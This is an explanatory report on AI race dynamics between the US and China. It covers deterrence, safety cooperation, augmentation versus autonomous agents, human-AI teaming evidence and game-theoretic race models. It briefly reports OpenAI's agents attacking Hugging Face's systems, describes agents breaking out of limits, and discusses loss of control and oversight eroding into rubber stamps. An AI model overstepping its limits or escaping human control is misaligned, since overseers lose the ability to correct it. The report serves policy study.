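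Other proposals would make deterrence less dangerous. Abecassis would draw the red line earlier, at chip factories and large concentrations of compute, which are easier to watch, though this would also stop much useful AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to become resilient enough to withstand a rival's breakthrough. A country that expects to survive coming second has less reason to race or to attack the leader. Their strategy would not interfere with American progress, but it would fail if superintelligence could overcome every defense.

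### Making the race safer without slowing it

Some analysts think Washington and Beijing can't slow the race but can still cooperate on safety. In University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that the United States can benefit from such cooperation without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing its own development. An AI agent that breaks out of its limits could spread damage through software and supply chains that both countries use.

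An incident channel would let one government warn the other before anyone mistook an accident for an attack. The two governments agreed in September to set one up. But a country that reports a failure helps everyone else while embarrassing itself, and it may expose a weakness to attackers. Officials would probably report incidents that had already crossed a border more readily than a dangerous experiment inside a laboratory.

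Shared tests would require more work but little trust. Each country could test its own models in the same way, for instance to see whether they help an amateur make a biological weapon, without giving the other country access to the models. The think tank IFP recommends that the two governments write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to verify compliance. That preparation would also preserve the option of slowing down later.

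Protection against theft is harder to share, because each country is one of the thieves the other fears most. Wildeford and Delaney judged in 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses to such thefts, including sanctions. China won't help protect American models from its own spies, but both governments have reason to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. American companies also need better security if they are to use their lead to proceed more cautiously, because a stolen model would end that lead overnight. Under MAIM, however, a very secure data center could look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

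These measures appeal to people who disagree about the race. Bessent criticized "alarmism" in October but called safe development and more cooperation with China desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that managing risk is a competitive advantage because accidents and misuse reduce what a country gains from AI. That is probably true of accidents a country can recover from. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a hotline and shared tests might reveal the danger, but the two governments would still need some way to stop.

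## The case for systems that extend human abilities instead of acting alone

Proposals for a ban, a slowdown or a race for the lead mainly concern how fast AI should advance. Other writers care more about what kind of AI people build. They favor systems that make people better at their work and would restrict systems that choose and carry out the work on their own. If they are right, people could have most of the benefits of AI without building superintelligence.

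In this debate, a human-augmented system is a person or team using technology that extends their abilities, while people still make the important decisions. An autonomous system is AI that sets intermediate goals and acts on them over long periods without a person approving each step.

### What counts as augmentation

The engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) proposed in *Augmenting Human Intellect* that computers be used to help people approach, understand and solve complex problems. He treated a person and their tools, concepts and methods as one system, so he counted better working habits as progress just as much as better machines. He wrote the report under contract for the US Air Force's research office.

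The word "augmentation" now covers at least three things. It can mean a person working with an AI tool, such as a doctor whose software marks suspicious areas on a scan. It can also mean an organization built around such people. A firm in which fifty employees direct thousands of AI agents extends its employees' abilities enormously, but they may see only a small part of what the agents do, and the firm can drift toward being an autonomous system with a few people at the top. Finally, the word can mean changing people themselves, through drugs, brain implants or genetic engineering.

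Enhancing people is by far the slowest of these options. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who favor it, expect it to take decades. A child with an engineered genome would need about twenty years to grow up, and today's brain implants mostly help people who have lost movement or speech. Opponents of superintelligence also disagree about whether enhancement is a good idea. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) lists human bioengineering, alongside weapons of mass destruction, among the technologies it says governments have rightly limited. Enhancement would need rules on medical safety, consent and fair access, which have little to do with rules for AI models. If superintelligence is only years away, something else would have to stop the race before enhancement could become an alternative.

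### A line around three properties

Aguirre wants governments to restrict systems that combine high levels of autonomy (independence of action), generality (the range of tasks a system can handle) and intelligence (competence at those tasks). He defines AGI as the combination of all three. OpenAI's definition of AGI, which *Keep the Future Human* quotes, begins with "a highly autonomous system".

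Systems that lack one of the properties are easier to manage. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but can do little else. A self-driving car acts by itself, but only on the road. GPT-4 could discuss almost anything but couldn't do much without supervision. Aguirre calls systems of this kind Tool AI. He doesn't consider them harmless; he compares them to a chainsaw, and systems with all the properties to a pet tiger.

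His proposed rules get stricter the more of these properties a system has. A system strong in none of them would face no requirements. If it were strong in one, the developer might need approval before deployment for a safety case, which is a documented argument that the risk is acceptable. If it were strong in two, the developer would also have to register the training with a national authority and submit to independent audits. If it were strong in all three, the authority would have to approve a safety plan before training began, and the finished system would need a shutdown switch that nobody could remove. Aguirre would prohibit models trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the ceiling in the draft treaty, until an international agreement raised the limit.

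Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if it performs long tasks without significant oversight, or "can easily be made to" do so. By that standard, the leading models of late 2026 probably belong in his strictest licensed tier. They answer questions in nearly every field, match experts in some, and carry out long programming jobs with little help. Aguirre was trying to prevent such systems in March 2025, but companies now sell them, so a government that adopted his tiers would have to license or withdraw existing products.

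Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI, and calls this a real drawback. He argues that waiting is reversible, because people could still build AGI later, once they knew how to do it safely, but they might not survive building it too soon. Waiting doesn't help those who would die in the meantime, so the choice depends on the same risk estimates as Bostrom's calculation.

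### AI that predicts, and AI for one field

Yoshua Bengio wants AI to be intelligent without having goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without trying to influence them. It could help researchers, check the actions of less trustworthy AI agents, and eventually help build superintelligence more safely. The proposal is therefore partly a plan for reaching superintelligence.

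Current chatbots learn first to imitate human text and then to give answers that people reward. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that both stages can teach a model goals that nobody specified. Imitating text can pass on the desires of the people who wrote it, and rewarding answers can teach the model to seek approval. A Scientist AI would instead learn only to estimate how likely a statement is to be true.

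The model's training data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". If a character in a novel begs for its life, the model would treat this as evidence about the character and the author, and would have no reason to copy the plea. Training would also never reward the model for what happened after people used its answers, so it couldn't learn to favor persuasive falsehoods. If the wider system needed to act, for instance by searching the web, separate code that people can inspect would carry out the action.

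A guardrail would then compare the odds of harm if the system answered against the odds if it stayed silent, and withhold the answer if the ratio exceeded a limit chosen by people. Suppose silence carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of harm and answering raises it to 1 in 100. The odds have gone up about tenfold, so a system with a limit of five would withhold the answer.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Serious harm would require many answers to be wrong in a coordinated way, and nothing in the training would push the model toward that. But while they describe what sorting claims from facts must achieve, they don't give a finished method for doing it. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the design would run into the same alignment failures as agents.

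The proof also excludes deliberate misuse and does not address agents that someone builds around the predictor. The second gap is large, because if a model can accurately predict which action would achieve a goal, a programmer needs only a short loop of code to carry out the best action and query the model again. LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, is itself researching agentic extensions, according to its paper *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

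In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), who runs Microsoft's AI division, proposes systems with restricted autonomy that each solve problems in one domain, such as medicine or clean energy. None of these would be a superintelligence in the usual sense. His main example is a Microsoft system that solved 85 percent of a set of very difficult diagnostic cases from a medical journal, compared with about 20 percent for human doctors. Microsoft says it will put human control ahead of maximum capability, according to Albergotti (2025) in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*.

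If the system is right four times as often as the doctor, as in Suleyman's example, it isn't obvious what the doctor's approval adds.

### Levels of autonomy in a cyber-defense team

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) divides autonomy into five levels according to how much of a program's behavior the model controls. All four researchers worked at Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents later attacked. The last column of the table below applies the levels to an invented team that defends a hospital's computer network.

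| Level | What the model controls | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Only its own output | Summarizes the night's security alerts |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Sends each alert to the right specialist |
| Tool call | How to carry out a task that people chose | Writes the search of server records that an analyst requested |
| Multi-step agent | Which available tools to use, when, and when to stop | Investigates an intrusion and disconnects infected machines |
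| Fully autonomous agent | New code that it writes and runs | Writes its own program to hunt the intruder and runs it across the network |

Mitchell and colleagues judged how increasing the autonomy of AI agents affects 14 values, such as privacy, accuracy and safety. They concluded that the risks grow with autonomy and that full autonomy has no clear benefit. Their analysis is more mixed than that conclusion, because they also found that more autonomous agents can be more helpful and, if they are accurate, more efficient. They relied on reasoning and did not measure harm at each level of autonomy. Their strongest example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

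The levels describe what the software can decide, while a separate rule can limit what it may do without permission. Suppose two hospitals buy the same multi-step agent, but only the first requires an analyst to approve each action. During a cyberattack, the agent in each hospital identifies an infected server and decides to disconnect it. The analyst in the first hospital knows that the server also runs the intensive care monitors and withholds approval until a nurse has moved the patients to other equipment. The second hospital stops the attack several minutes sooner, but its monitors stop working. The second hospital would have done better if the server had run nothing critical.

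### How the rules would differ

The two hospitals need different kinds of oversight, even though they use the same model.

| | Team that approves each action | System that needs no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Main hazard | Misuse, and too much power for whoever controls the tools | Actions that nobody intended and nobody can stop |
| Liability for harm | Whoever was careless, often the user or employer | The developer and operator, even if they took care |
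| Where checks apply | The user's identity, skill and purpose | Training, testing, internal use and deployment |
| What a treaty would have to inspect | Workplaces, approval records and uses | Training runs, data centers and running copies of the model |

A capable AI tool makes misuse easier because it removes the need for willing helpers. Aguirre points out that somebody who wants chemical weapons today must find a team of chemists and persuade them to commit a crime. An obedient AI chemist would need no persuading. Similarly, a president who wants to ignore an election needs the cooperation of thousands of officials and soldiers, some of whom may refuse. With good enough AI, the president might need far fewer of them.

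Human approval does not prevent this if the person giving it is the problem. Releasing powerful models for anyone to download would spread power more widely, but users could remove the safeguards. Aguirre prefers publicly owned AI developers, and assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first.

Aguirre would hold the makers of highly autonomous, general and intelligent systems strictly liable, so a victim wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Everyone responsible for the system would share the liability, and executives could face personal penalties for gross negligence. Developers of more limited systems could return to ordinary liability by showing, for example, that their AI was "passive", meaning that it couldn't do much by itself even after modest changes. The first hospital's agent would fail this test because an administrator could turn off the approval step in a minute.

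Aguirre therefore distinguishes between kinds of software, while the distinction between human-augmented and autonomous systems depends on how people use the software. A rule about use would let hospitals benefit from the most capable agents under supervision. A rule about the software would give up some of those benefits, but it wouldn't depend on millions of users leaving the approval step switched on.

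The difference matters even more for a treaty. A military cyber unit could have officers approve every action during an inspection, then remove the approval step that evening. To rule this out, inspectors would need permanent access to some of the most secret offices in each country. The draft treaty avoids the problem by limiting training, which happens in fewer and larger places. A treaty could also allow powerful models only if they were narrow or had no goals, as Suleyman and Bengio propose. Inspectors would then have to examine how developers trained a model as well as how much compute they used.

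### How well people and AI work together

The case for augmentation assumes that people add something to what the AI can do. Researchers have tested this in hundreds of experiments, and the results depend mostly on whether the person or the AI is better at the task.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. If only accuracy mattered, it would on average have been better to use the stronger of the two alone.

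When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one research team that used the same setup for different tasks. In identifying birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people know when to trust their own judgment only if they are good at the task.

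Those experiments mostly predate modern chatbots. *AutoAnalysis*, an update the same group published in October 2026, covers 1,955 results. People with AI still did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35, a somewhat larger gap than before. The results vary widely between experiments, so the average is a poor predictor for any particular job.

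*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalyzed 8,723 clinical judgments in six settings. In every setting, clinicians with AI support did better than clinicians without it but worse than the AI alone. In melanoma diagnosis, also giving clinicians the AI's explanations slightly widened the gap between them and the AI alone. By contrast, the paper cites a programming benchmark on which an AI agent alone passed 0.67 percent of the tasks, people alone passed 18.89 percent, and the two together passed 31.11 percent. That agent was very weak, and a stronger one might reverse the result.

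People might work better with AI if they had a chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the papers in the 2024 analysis and found that participants typically completed about 30 trials in one session without learning whether they were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions with this feedback. Combined performance was about 0.34 higher in those conditions, and higher still where the AI also gave explanations. The evidence is tentative because no experiment had compared the same task with and without feedback.

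If people need feedback to be useful, human approval will work best for frequent decisions whose results are known quickly. A hospital analyst learns within hours whether an alert was false, but nobody gets thirty rounds of practice at deciding whether to trust an AI's warning of a nuclear attack.

The way a team divides its work matters too. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work on advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. Those with an agent produced 50 percent more ads each, with better text but worse images, and their ads were more alike. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) found that adding members to a team could lower its performance unless somebody coordinated them. Teams did better when they had a shared memory and a designated member who approved certain actions.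 However, the approvers in those 1,482 sessions were simulated, so they didn't get tired or bored as real people do.

None of these studies tests the main safety reason for keeping a person in charge, which is that the person might prevent a catastrophe, as the officers did in 1980. The studies measure average performance on tasks where mistakes do little harm. Preventing one catastrophe could justify keeping a person who makes a system slightly less accurate, but on most days only the loss of accuracy is visible.

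### Why competition removes the person

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that competition will push people out of the process whatever designers intend. He first points out that if people account for a fraction *h* of the time a process takes, even infinitely fast machines can't make it more than 1/*h* times as fast. A financial firm whose human supervisor accounts for half the time each trade takes can at most double its speed, while rivals without one can go much faster.

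Suppose the agent in the first hospital takes one minute to analyze an intrusion and the analyst takes nine minutes to approve the response. An agent ten times as fast would cut the total from ten minutes to just over nine. Removing the analyst's approval as well would cut it to six seconds. Attackers who use AI won't wait for that approval, and it makes up a larger share of the delay as the agent gets faster.

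Chess shows how the human role can shrink. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, they mainly chose among the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

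The person can also keep the role but lose any real influence over decisions. Gwern writes that the US drone program grew faster than the Air Force could find pilots, and that the pressure was slowly turning its overseers into rubber stamps. The same could happen to a hospital's analysts. An analyst who spends three minutes on each decision can make 160 decisions in an eight-hour shift. If attacks become ten times as frequent and the hospital hires nobody, each decision gets 18 seconds. Mitchell and colleagues write that people are more likely to trust a system when they shouldn't if it is usually right. Few analysts will study a recommendation carefully after seeing a thousand good ones.

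Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. A system that can run experiments, choose its own training data and decide how long to think will learn more than one that answers questions about a fixed set of data. An agent can also behave like a tool by declining to act, so in principle it never has to do worse. This shows that agents can match tools in ability if they learn when to hold back, but not that they are as safe. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Aren't AIs just tools?* that training for effectiveness tends to make AI more like an agent even if nobody asks for one.

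A 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research center at Oxford, is more optimistic. It argues that strongly self-modifying agents become less useful as they become easier to build, because by then the world will have other systems with superintelligent capabilities. A government with excellent specialized AI for research, defense and planning would gain little from one agent that did everything. This is plausible for work where speed isn't decisive, but less convincing for cyber defense or financial trading, where the need for speed gives operators a reason to remove people even from specialized systems.

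Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters can slow the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Airliners still carry pilots, even though the planes could do much of the work without them. Regulators can require every airline to carry a pilot, so no airline loses business by carrying one. AI developers have no such common rule. Suleyman acknowledges that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster, and that companies and governments would have to coordinate to overcome this.

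### Whether states would race for better tools

Augmentation would limit how much a race could accelerate, if governments could enforce it. Suppose people had to do a tenth of the work of AI research, measured by how long the work took before automation. However fast the machines became, research could then run at most ten times as fast as before, and a generation of models that once took 12 months would take at least 1.2. Generations could not keep getting shorter, a process that might otherwise turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Outsiders would have longer to notice a rival's progress and respond. In their deterrence proposal, Hendrycks and his co-authors draw the red line in a similar place.

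But the race would probably continue, because powerful tools are worth having. Engelbart's first customer was an air force. If a thousand American engineers with AI could break into any computer in China, the Chinese government wouldn't feel safer because a person approved each attack. Such tools could also help design weapons, track submarines or run a larger economy.

Like Miotti, Aguirre thinks no state would gain from a superintelligence, because nobody could control it. A government that accepted this argument would have less reason to race toward superintelligence and more reason to race for the best tools it could control.

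He would direct that effort into a public program, like the Apollo moon landings, to develop secure software, chips that governments can monitor, and AI for science. Much of this is defensive and would threaten nobody. The rest could alarm a rival, especially AI that finds software flaws, which helps attackers as well as defenders.

Aguirre notes that no military has built an army of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, though the technology probably exists, as evidence that states can choose to hold back. But the example makes restraint look easier than it would be with AI. Engineered soldiers would take two decades to grow up and might lose to a cheap drone, so governments gave up little by not making them. Removing human approval from an AI system takes minutes and can bring an immediate advantage. During a crisis, neither Washington nor Beijing could tell whether the other still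 had people approving each action, and each would have a reason to stop waiting for approval from its own people.

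## Whether racing is in a country's interest

A government may be racing only because it does not trust its rival to hold back, in which case it needs reassurance. If it would race even against a rival it trusted, it needs some other reason to stop, such as a penalty or a better offer. These two kinds of government can look the same from outside because both may be racing. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to distinguish them.

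Two countries face a trust dilemma when each would rather hold back if the other does, but races if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race even if it were sure the other would hold back. Which dilemma the United States and China face depends on how dangerous a race is and how much the winner gains.

### A worked model

In this illustrative model with invented numbers, two countries each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and *r* to its rival, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. If both hold back, each gets *h*. The chance of disaster is *d* if one country races and *D* if both do. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

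A country that races alone can expect 1 − *d*, and its restrained rival can expect (1 − *d*)*r*. If both race, each can expect (1 − *D*)(1 + *r*)/2. Mutual restraint is stable, meaning that neither country gains by breaking it, if

*h* > 1 − *d*

Racing is the best reply to a rival that races if

(1 − *D*)(1 + *r*)/2 > (1 − *d*)*r*

Suppose mutual restraint is worth 0.8 to a country and a rival's safe win is worth 0.2. The table shows the payoff the country can expect at three levels of danger.

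| Chance of disaster (one races / both race) | Rival holds back: race | Rival holds back: hold back | Rival races: race | Rival races: hold back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 20% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.18 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30% / 50% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.14 | Trust dilemma |
| 30% / 90% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.14 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

In the prisoner's dilemma, both countries race and get 0.48, when they could have had 0.80 if both had held back. In the trust dilemma, a country should hold back only if it is at least 62 percent sure that its rival will too. In the last row, a race between two countries is so likely to end in disaster that each would do better to let the other win.

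People can therefore agree on how a race works and still disagree about whether to join one. With these payoffs, mutual restraint is stable only if racing alone carries a risk of more than 20 percent. A government that put that risk at 10 percent, the figure many experts give for extinction, would race. With the same estimate, it would hold back if it valued mutual restraint at 0.95, because winning would then gain it little.

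### How careful competitors will be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that every team races and models how much caution each one takes. Teams differ in skill, and each chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score for skill minus caution builds the first powerful AI. Its level of caution is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a caution level of 0.5 has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster. The more hostile the teams are, the less they value a rival's success, and at full hostility they consider it as bad as a disaster.

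If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, they all settle on a caution level of

*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

up to a maximum of 1. Here *n* is the number of teams, *e* is their hostility on a scale from 0 to 1, and *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with caution. With *μ* = 1 and full hostility, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Halving the hostility removes the risk with two teams and lowers it to 60 percent with five.

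The risk in this example is higher if every team knows how skilled the others are. At full hostility, it rises to 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. But adding teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than caution. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

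The result about information complicates the case for more openness about AI, since developers can already see from public benchmarks how close their rivals are. But teams in this model can't make promises, so the result doesn't cover information about whether a rival has kept one. An inspector who reported only whether a country was respecting its limits could build trust without revealing how close that country was to winning.

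*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned, includes opposing views on whether a faster race would be safer. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI in which governments misjudge one another's abilities and intentions, and that a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage sees speed itself as the problem, because competitors already neglect safety to save time. Governments could address both concerns by sharing more information and slowing down, but their rivalry encourages both haste and secrecy.

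### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They argue that if both are true, a race is extremely dangerous.

The first danger is war, because a nuclear power might attack a US project to build superintelligence in order to protect its nuclear deterrent. The United States could avoid this risk if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, but then it would have no reason to race them. It could try to hide the project, which would be very hard at the necessary scale. Rivals might also hold off if they were confident of winning, but they would be confident only if the race were so close that nobody had time for safety. Better security would give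 rivals more reason to attack, because they couldn't steal the technology.

Katzke and Futerman also expect a decisive advantage to make losing control of the AI more likely. The leader's AI would have to improve too fast for anyone to copy it, which would leave its developers little time to adapt their safety methods. Even if the developers kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country, so a US race to protect democracy from China could lead to a coup at home.

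One paper concludes that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country does best by holding back if it can trust the others to do the same. In one of its examples, the United States sees a 10 percent risk in building a superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. A rational American government would go ahead, but an agreement that made a Chinese project unlikely enough would change its decision.

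Katzke and Futerman think that such an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than mutual racing. The worked model suggests that what each country could gain by cheating matters too. If the lone racer's risk in the trust dilemma fell from 30 to 21 percent, mutual restraint and mutual racing would still be worth 0.80 and 0.30, but each country would need to be 93 percent sure that its rival would hold back, instead of 62 percent.

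### When danger isn't enough

The strongest reply to Katzke and Futerman is that a race can be dangerous for everyone and still be a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show this with a model of two countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country rushes, both bear a cost *c*. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival rushes has a chance *x* of finishing first. Rushing is the best choice whatever the rival does if

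(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose first place is worth 100 and second place 20, and the slower country wins 30 percent of the time. Both countries will rush unless the danger lowers the value each expects by more than 16.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence. They say a "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval is enough to make both countries prefer restraint. In the RAND model, such a chance is enough only if the expected harm exceeds what a country gains by rushing.

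They could answer that the dangers add up. If a project carried a 10 percent chance of war, a 10 percent chance of losing control and a 5 percent chance of a coup, and these risks were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 23 percent, just enough to make restraint stable in the worked model. But the people deciding whether to race might be the ones who would take power in a coup, and they might not consider it a disaster.

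The RAND model also makes racing look more attractive by assuming that the danger is the same whether one country rushes or both do. A country therefore adds no danger by joining a race that its rival has started, so joining is always the best reply. This rules out the last row of the table. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that countries might choose differently if two countries racing were more dangerous than one.

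In another version of their model, the race has many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Until then, both countries earn returns from ordinary AI, and each can punish the other for rushing by rushing in every later round. If each round has a 90 percent chance of passing without AGI, a country can expect nine rounds of ordinary returns, which may be worth protecting. At 50 percent, it can expect only one. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain once AGI seems near, which is a reason to negotiate early.

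These models treat the countries as equals. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) instead model a leader and a laggard, and assume that whoever wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster. They find that mutual restraint can serve both countries if their governments consider a disaster bad enough, but that in some cases the leader pauses while the laggard races. Suppose the leader would win an equal contest 90 percent of the time, losing is worth nothing, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. By their formulas, the leader should pause, whatever the laggard does, if a disaster is at least about as bad as winning is good. The laggard should race against a paused leader unless a disaster is at least about 3.7 times as bad as winning is good.

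This supports American fears about pausing alone, even though two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. However, a country that "pauses" in this model can still win the race while moving more slowly and taking full precautions, so the model describes very careful development better than a moratorium.

### Forty-three war games

War games can include the secrecy, misunderstandings and bargaining that simple models leave out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of the tabletop game *Intelligence Rising*, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams represent the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies. In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses up to two policies and decides how to spend its research effort, openly or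 in secret. A facilitator works out the consequences, often with dice. In most games, a final roll determines whether the most advanced AI is safe.

No team delayed deploying that AI because of an imminent safety concern, though facilitators offered the choice in almost every game. In quite a few games, the side behind attacked to stop the leader. Teams often stole models and research secrets. They rarely agreed to slow down or build the most advanced AI together, and when they did, somebody usually cheated. The games that ended well almost always involved cooperation, and in some of them the players had paused before the last stage of development.

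This is weak evidence about how governments would behave. It consists of the impressions of three facilitators, who also designed the game and helped write the paper, and who had written records of only 17 sessions. The rules reward winning. After a treaty, the facilitator may secretly ask each team whether it wants to cheat, which could prompt cheating that players wouldn't otherwise have considered. The players were mostly young, well-educated people from Europe and North America. Many already worked on AI or were training to, which makes their refusal to delay more striking. Katzke and Futerman cite the attacks in these games to support their warning about war, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate evidence for it.

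### Whether being first is decisive

The case for racing depends heavily on how much better it is to come first than second. James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, doubts that even AGI could free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. The country would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop any that survived. Nobody could test either plan under real conditions, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. Fearon worries more that AGI would help small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

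His argument is strongest for AI that is about as capable as people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. But a government can't count on an advantage that nobody knows how to achieve, so this uncertainty doesn't favor racing.

A country can also be much stronger than another without being able to control it. Mateusz, writing for Convergence Analysis, the research group where Katzke works, points to American failures in Vietnam and Afghanistan. He adds that in the 1950s the United States didn't try to preserve its nuclear lead by attacking the Soviet Union. Because destroying a society is easier than governing it, an AI might be able to wreck civilization but not give either side a victory it would want. In that case, racing would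 still carry most of the danger, but winning would bring little of the expected benefit.

Coming second is more bearable if victory is less decisive. In the worked model, suppose a rival's safe win is worth 0.9 and mutual restraint 0.95. Restraint is then the best choice whatever the rival does, even at the lowest level of danger in the table. But mutual restraint might still be worth only 0.8, because it would delay cures and economic growth. Each country would then race if the other held back, and hold back if the other raced. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

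The leader can also try to make coming second less frightening by promising its rivals independence and a share of the benefits. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that good outcomes often depended on such guarantees. But a country with a decisive advantage could break its promise, and nobody could stop it.

Leaders' beliefs may matter more than whether Fearon is right. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that fear of a disarming attack could lead a country to strike first even if no such attack were possible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that leaders might instead dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They would then be less likely to start a war over it, but also less careful about keeping it under control.

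### Whether there is a finish line

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that few technologies have a finish line. Thomas Edison and Henry Ford got rich, but electricity and cars didn't let one country rule the others, and every developed country now has both. Nuclear weapons were different, because a country either had them or didn't. He thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, and that a country two years behind has somewhat worse AI, which it can improve by copying or stealing.

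Alexander makes an exception for recursive self-improvement so fast that a six-month lead becomes insurmountable overnight. But he thinks nobody could control such a system, because its developers couldn't correct one version before the next appeared. He also accuses some people of inconsistency, because they call AI an ordinary technology when others worry about safety but a race that must be won when others propose delay.

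His argument is persuasive for the extremes, but AI progress might fall between them, taking several months. That would be slow enough for developers to correct mistakes but too fast for a rival to catch up. People who want to use a national lead for safety are hoping for something like this.

Being first may also matter less if AI spreads slowly through the economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Katzke and Futerman cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe suggesting that a country can stay militarily competitive without leading the development of such a technology. Rivals can adopt the technology too, so the leader may never pull far enough ahead to dominate them. Chan told Congress that China mainly wants to put AI to use, and Abraham and colleagues also see signs of this, so the United States and China may partly be competing for different things.

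Hong's 2026 tests, which the top-ranked models failed, are evidence for slow adoption. But frontier developers can still use AI to build better AI even if adoption is slow elsewhere, and by late 2026 AI was already doing much of their coding. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that this may be an early stage of the feedback loop that could produce a finish line. It also cites a 2023 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers gave at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

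The survey records expectations, and faster coding doesn't show that any developer is about to get far ahead of the others. Alexander doubts a sudden takeoff partly because compute is often the bottleneck. If AI-run research were already producing a runaway lead, the leader's margin should be growing, because its better models would speed up its own work the most. But the published comparisons suggest that Chinese developers have been catching up. A runaway lead would probably appear first, however, in models that companies haven't released.

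A government can't wait until it is certain where the finish line is, because the race might be over by then. But it can consider which conditions would have to hold for racing to be in its interest. AI would have to improve too quickly for rivals to catch up, yet slowly enough for its developers to keep control, and rivals would have to let those developers finish without stopping them.

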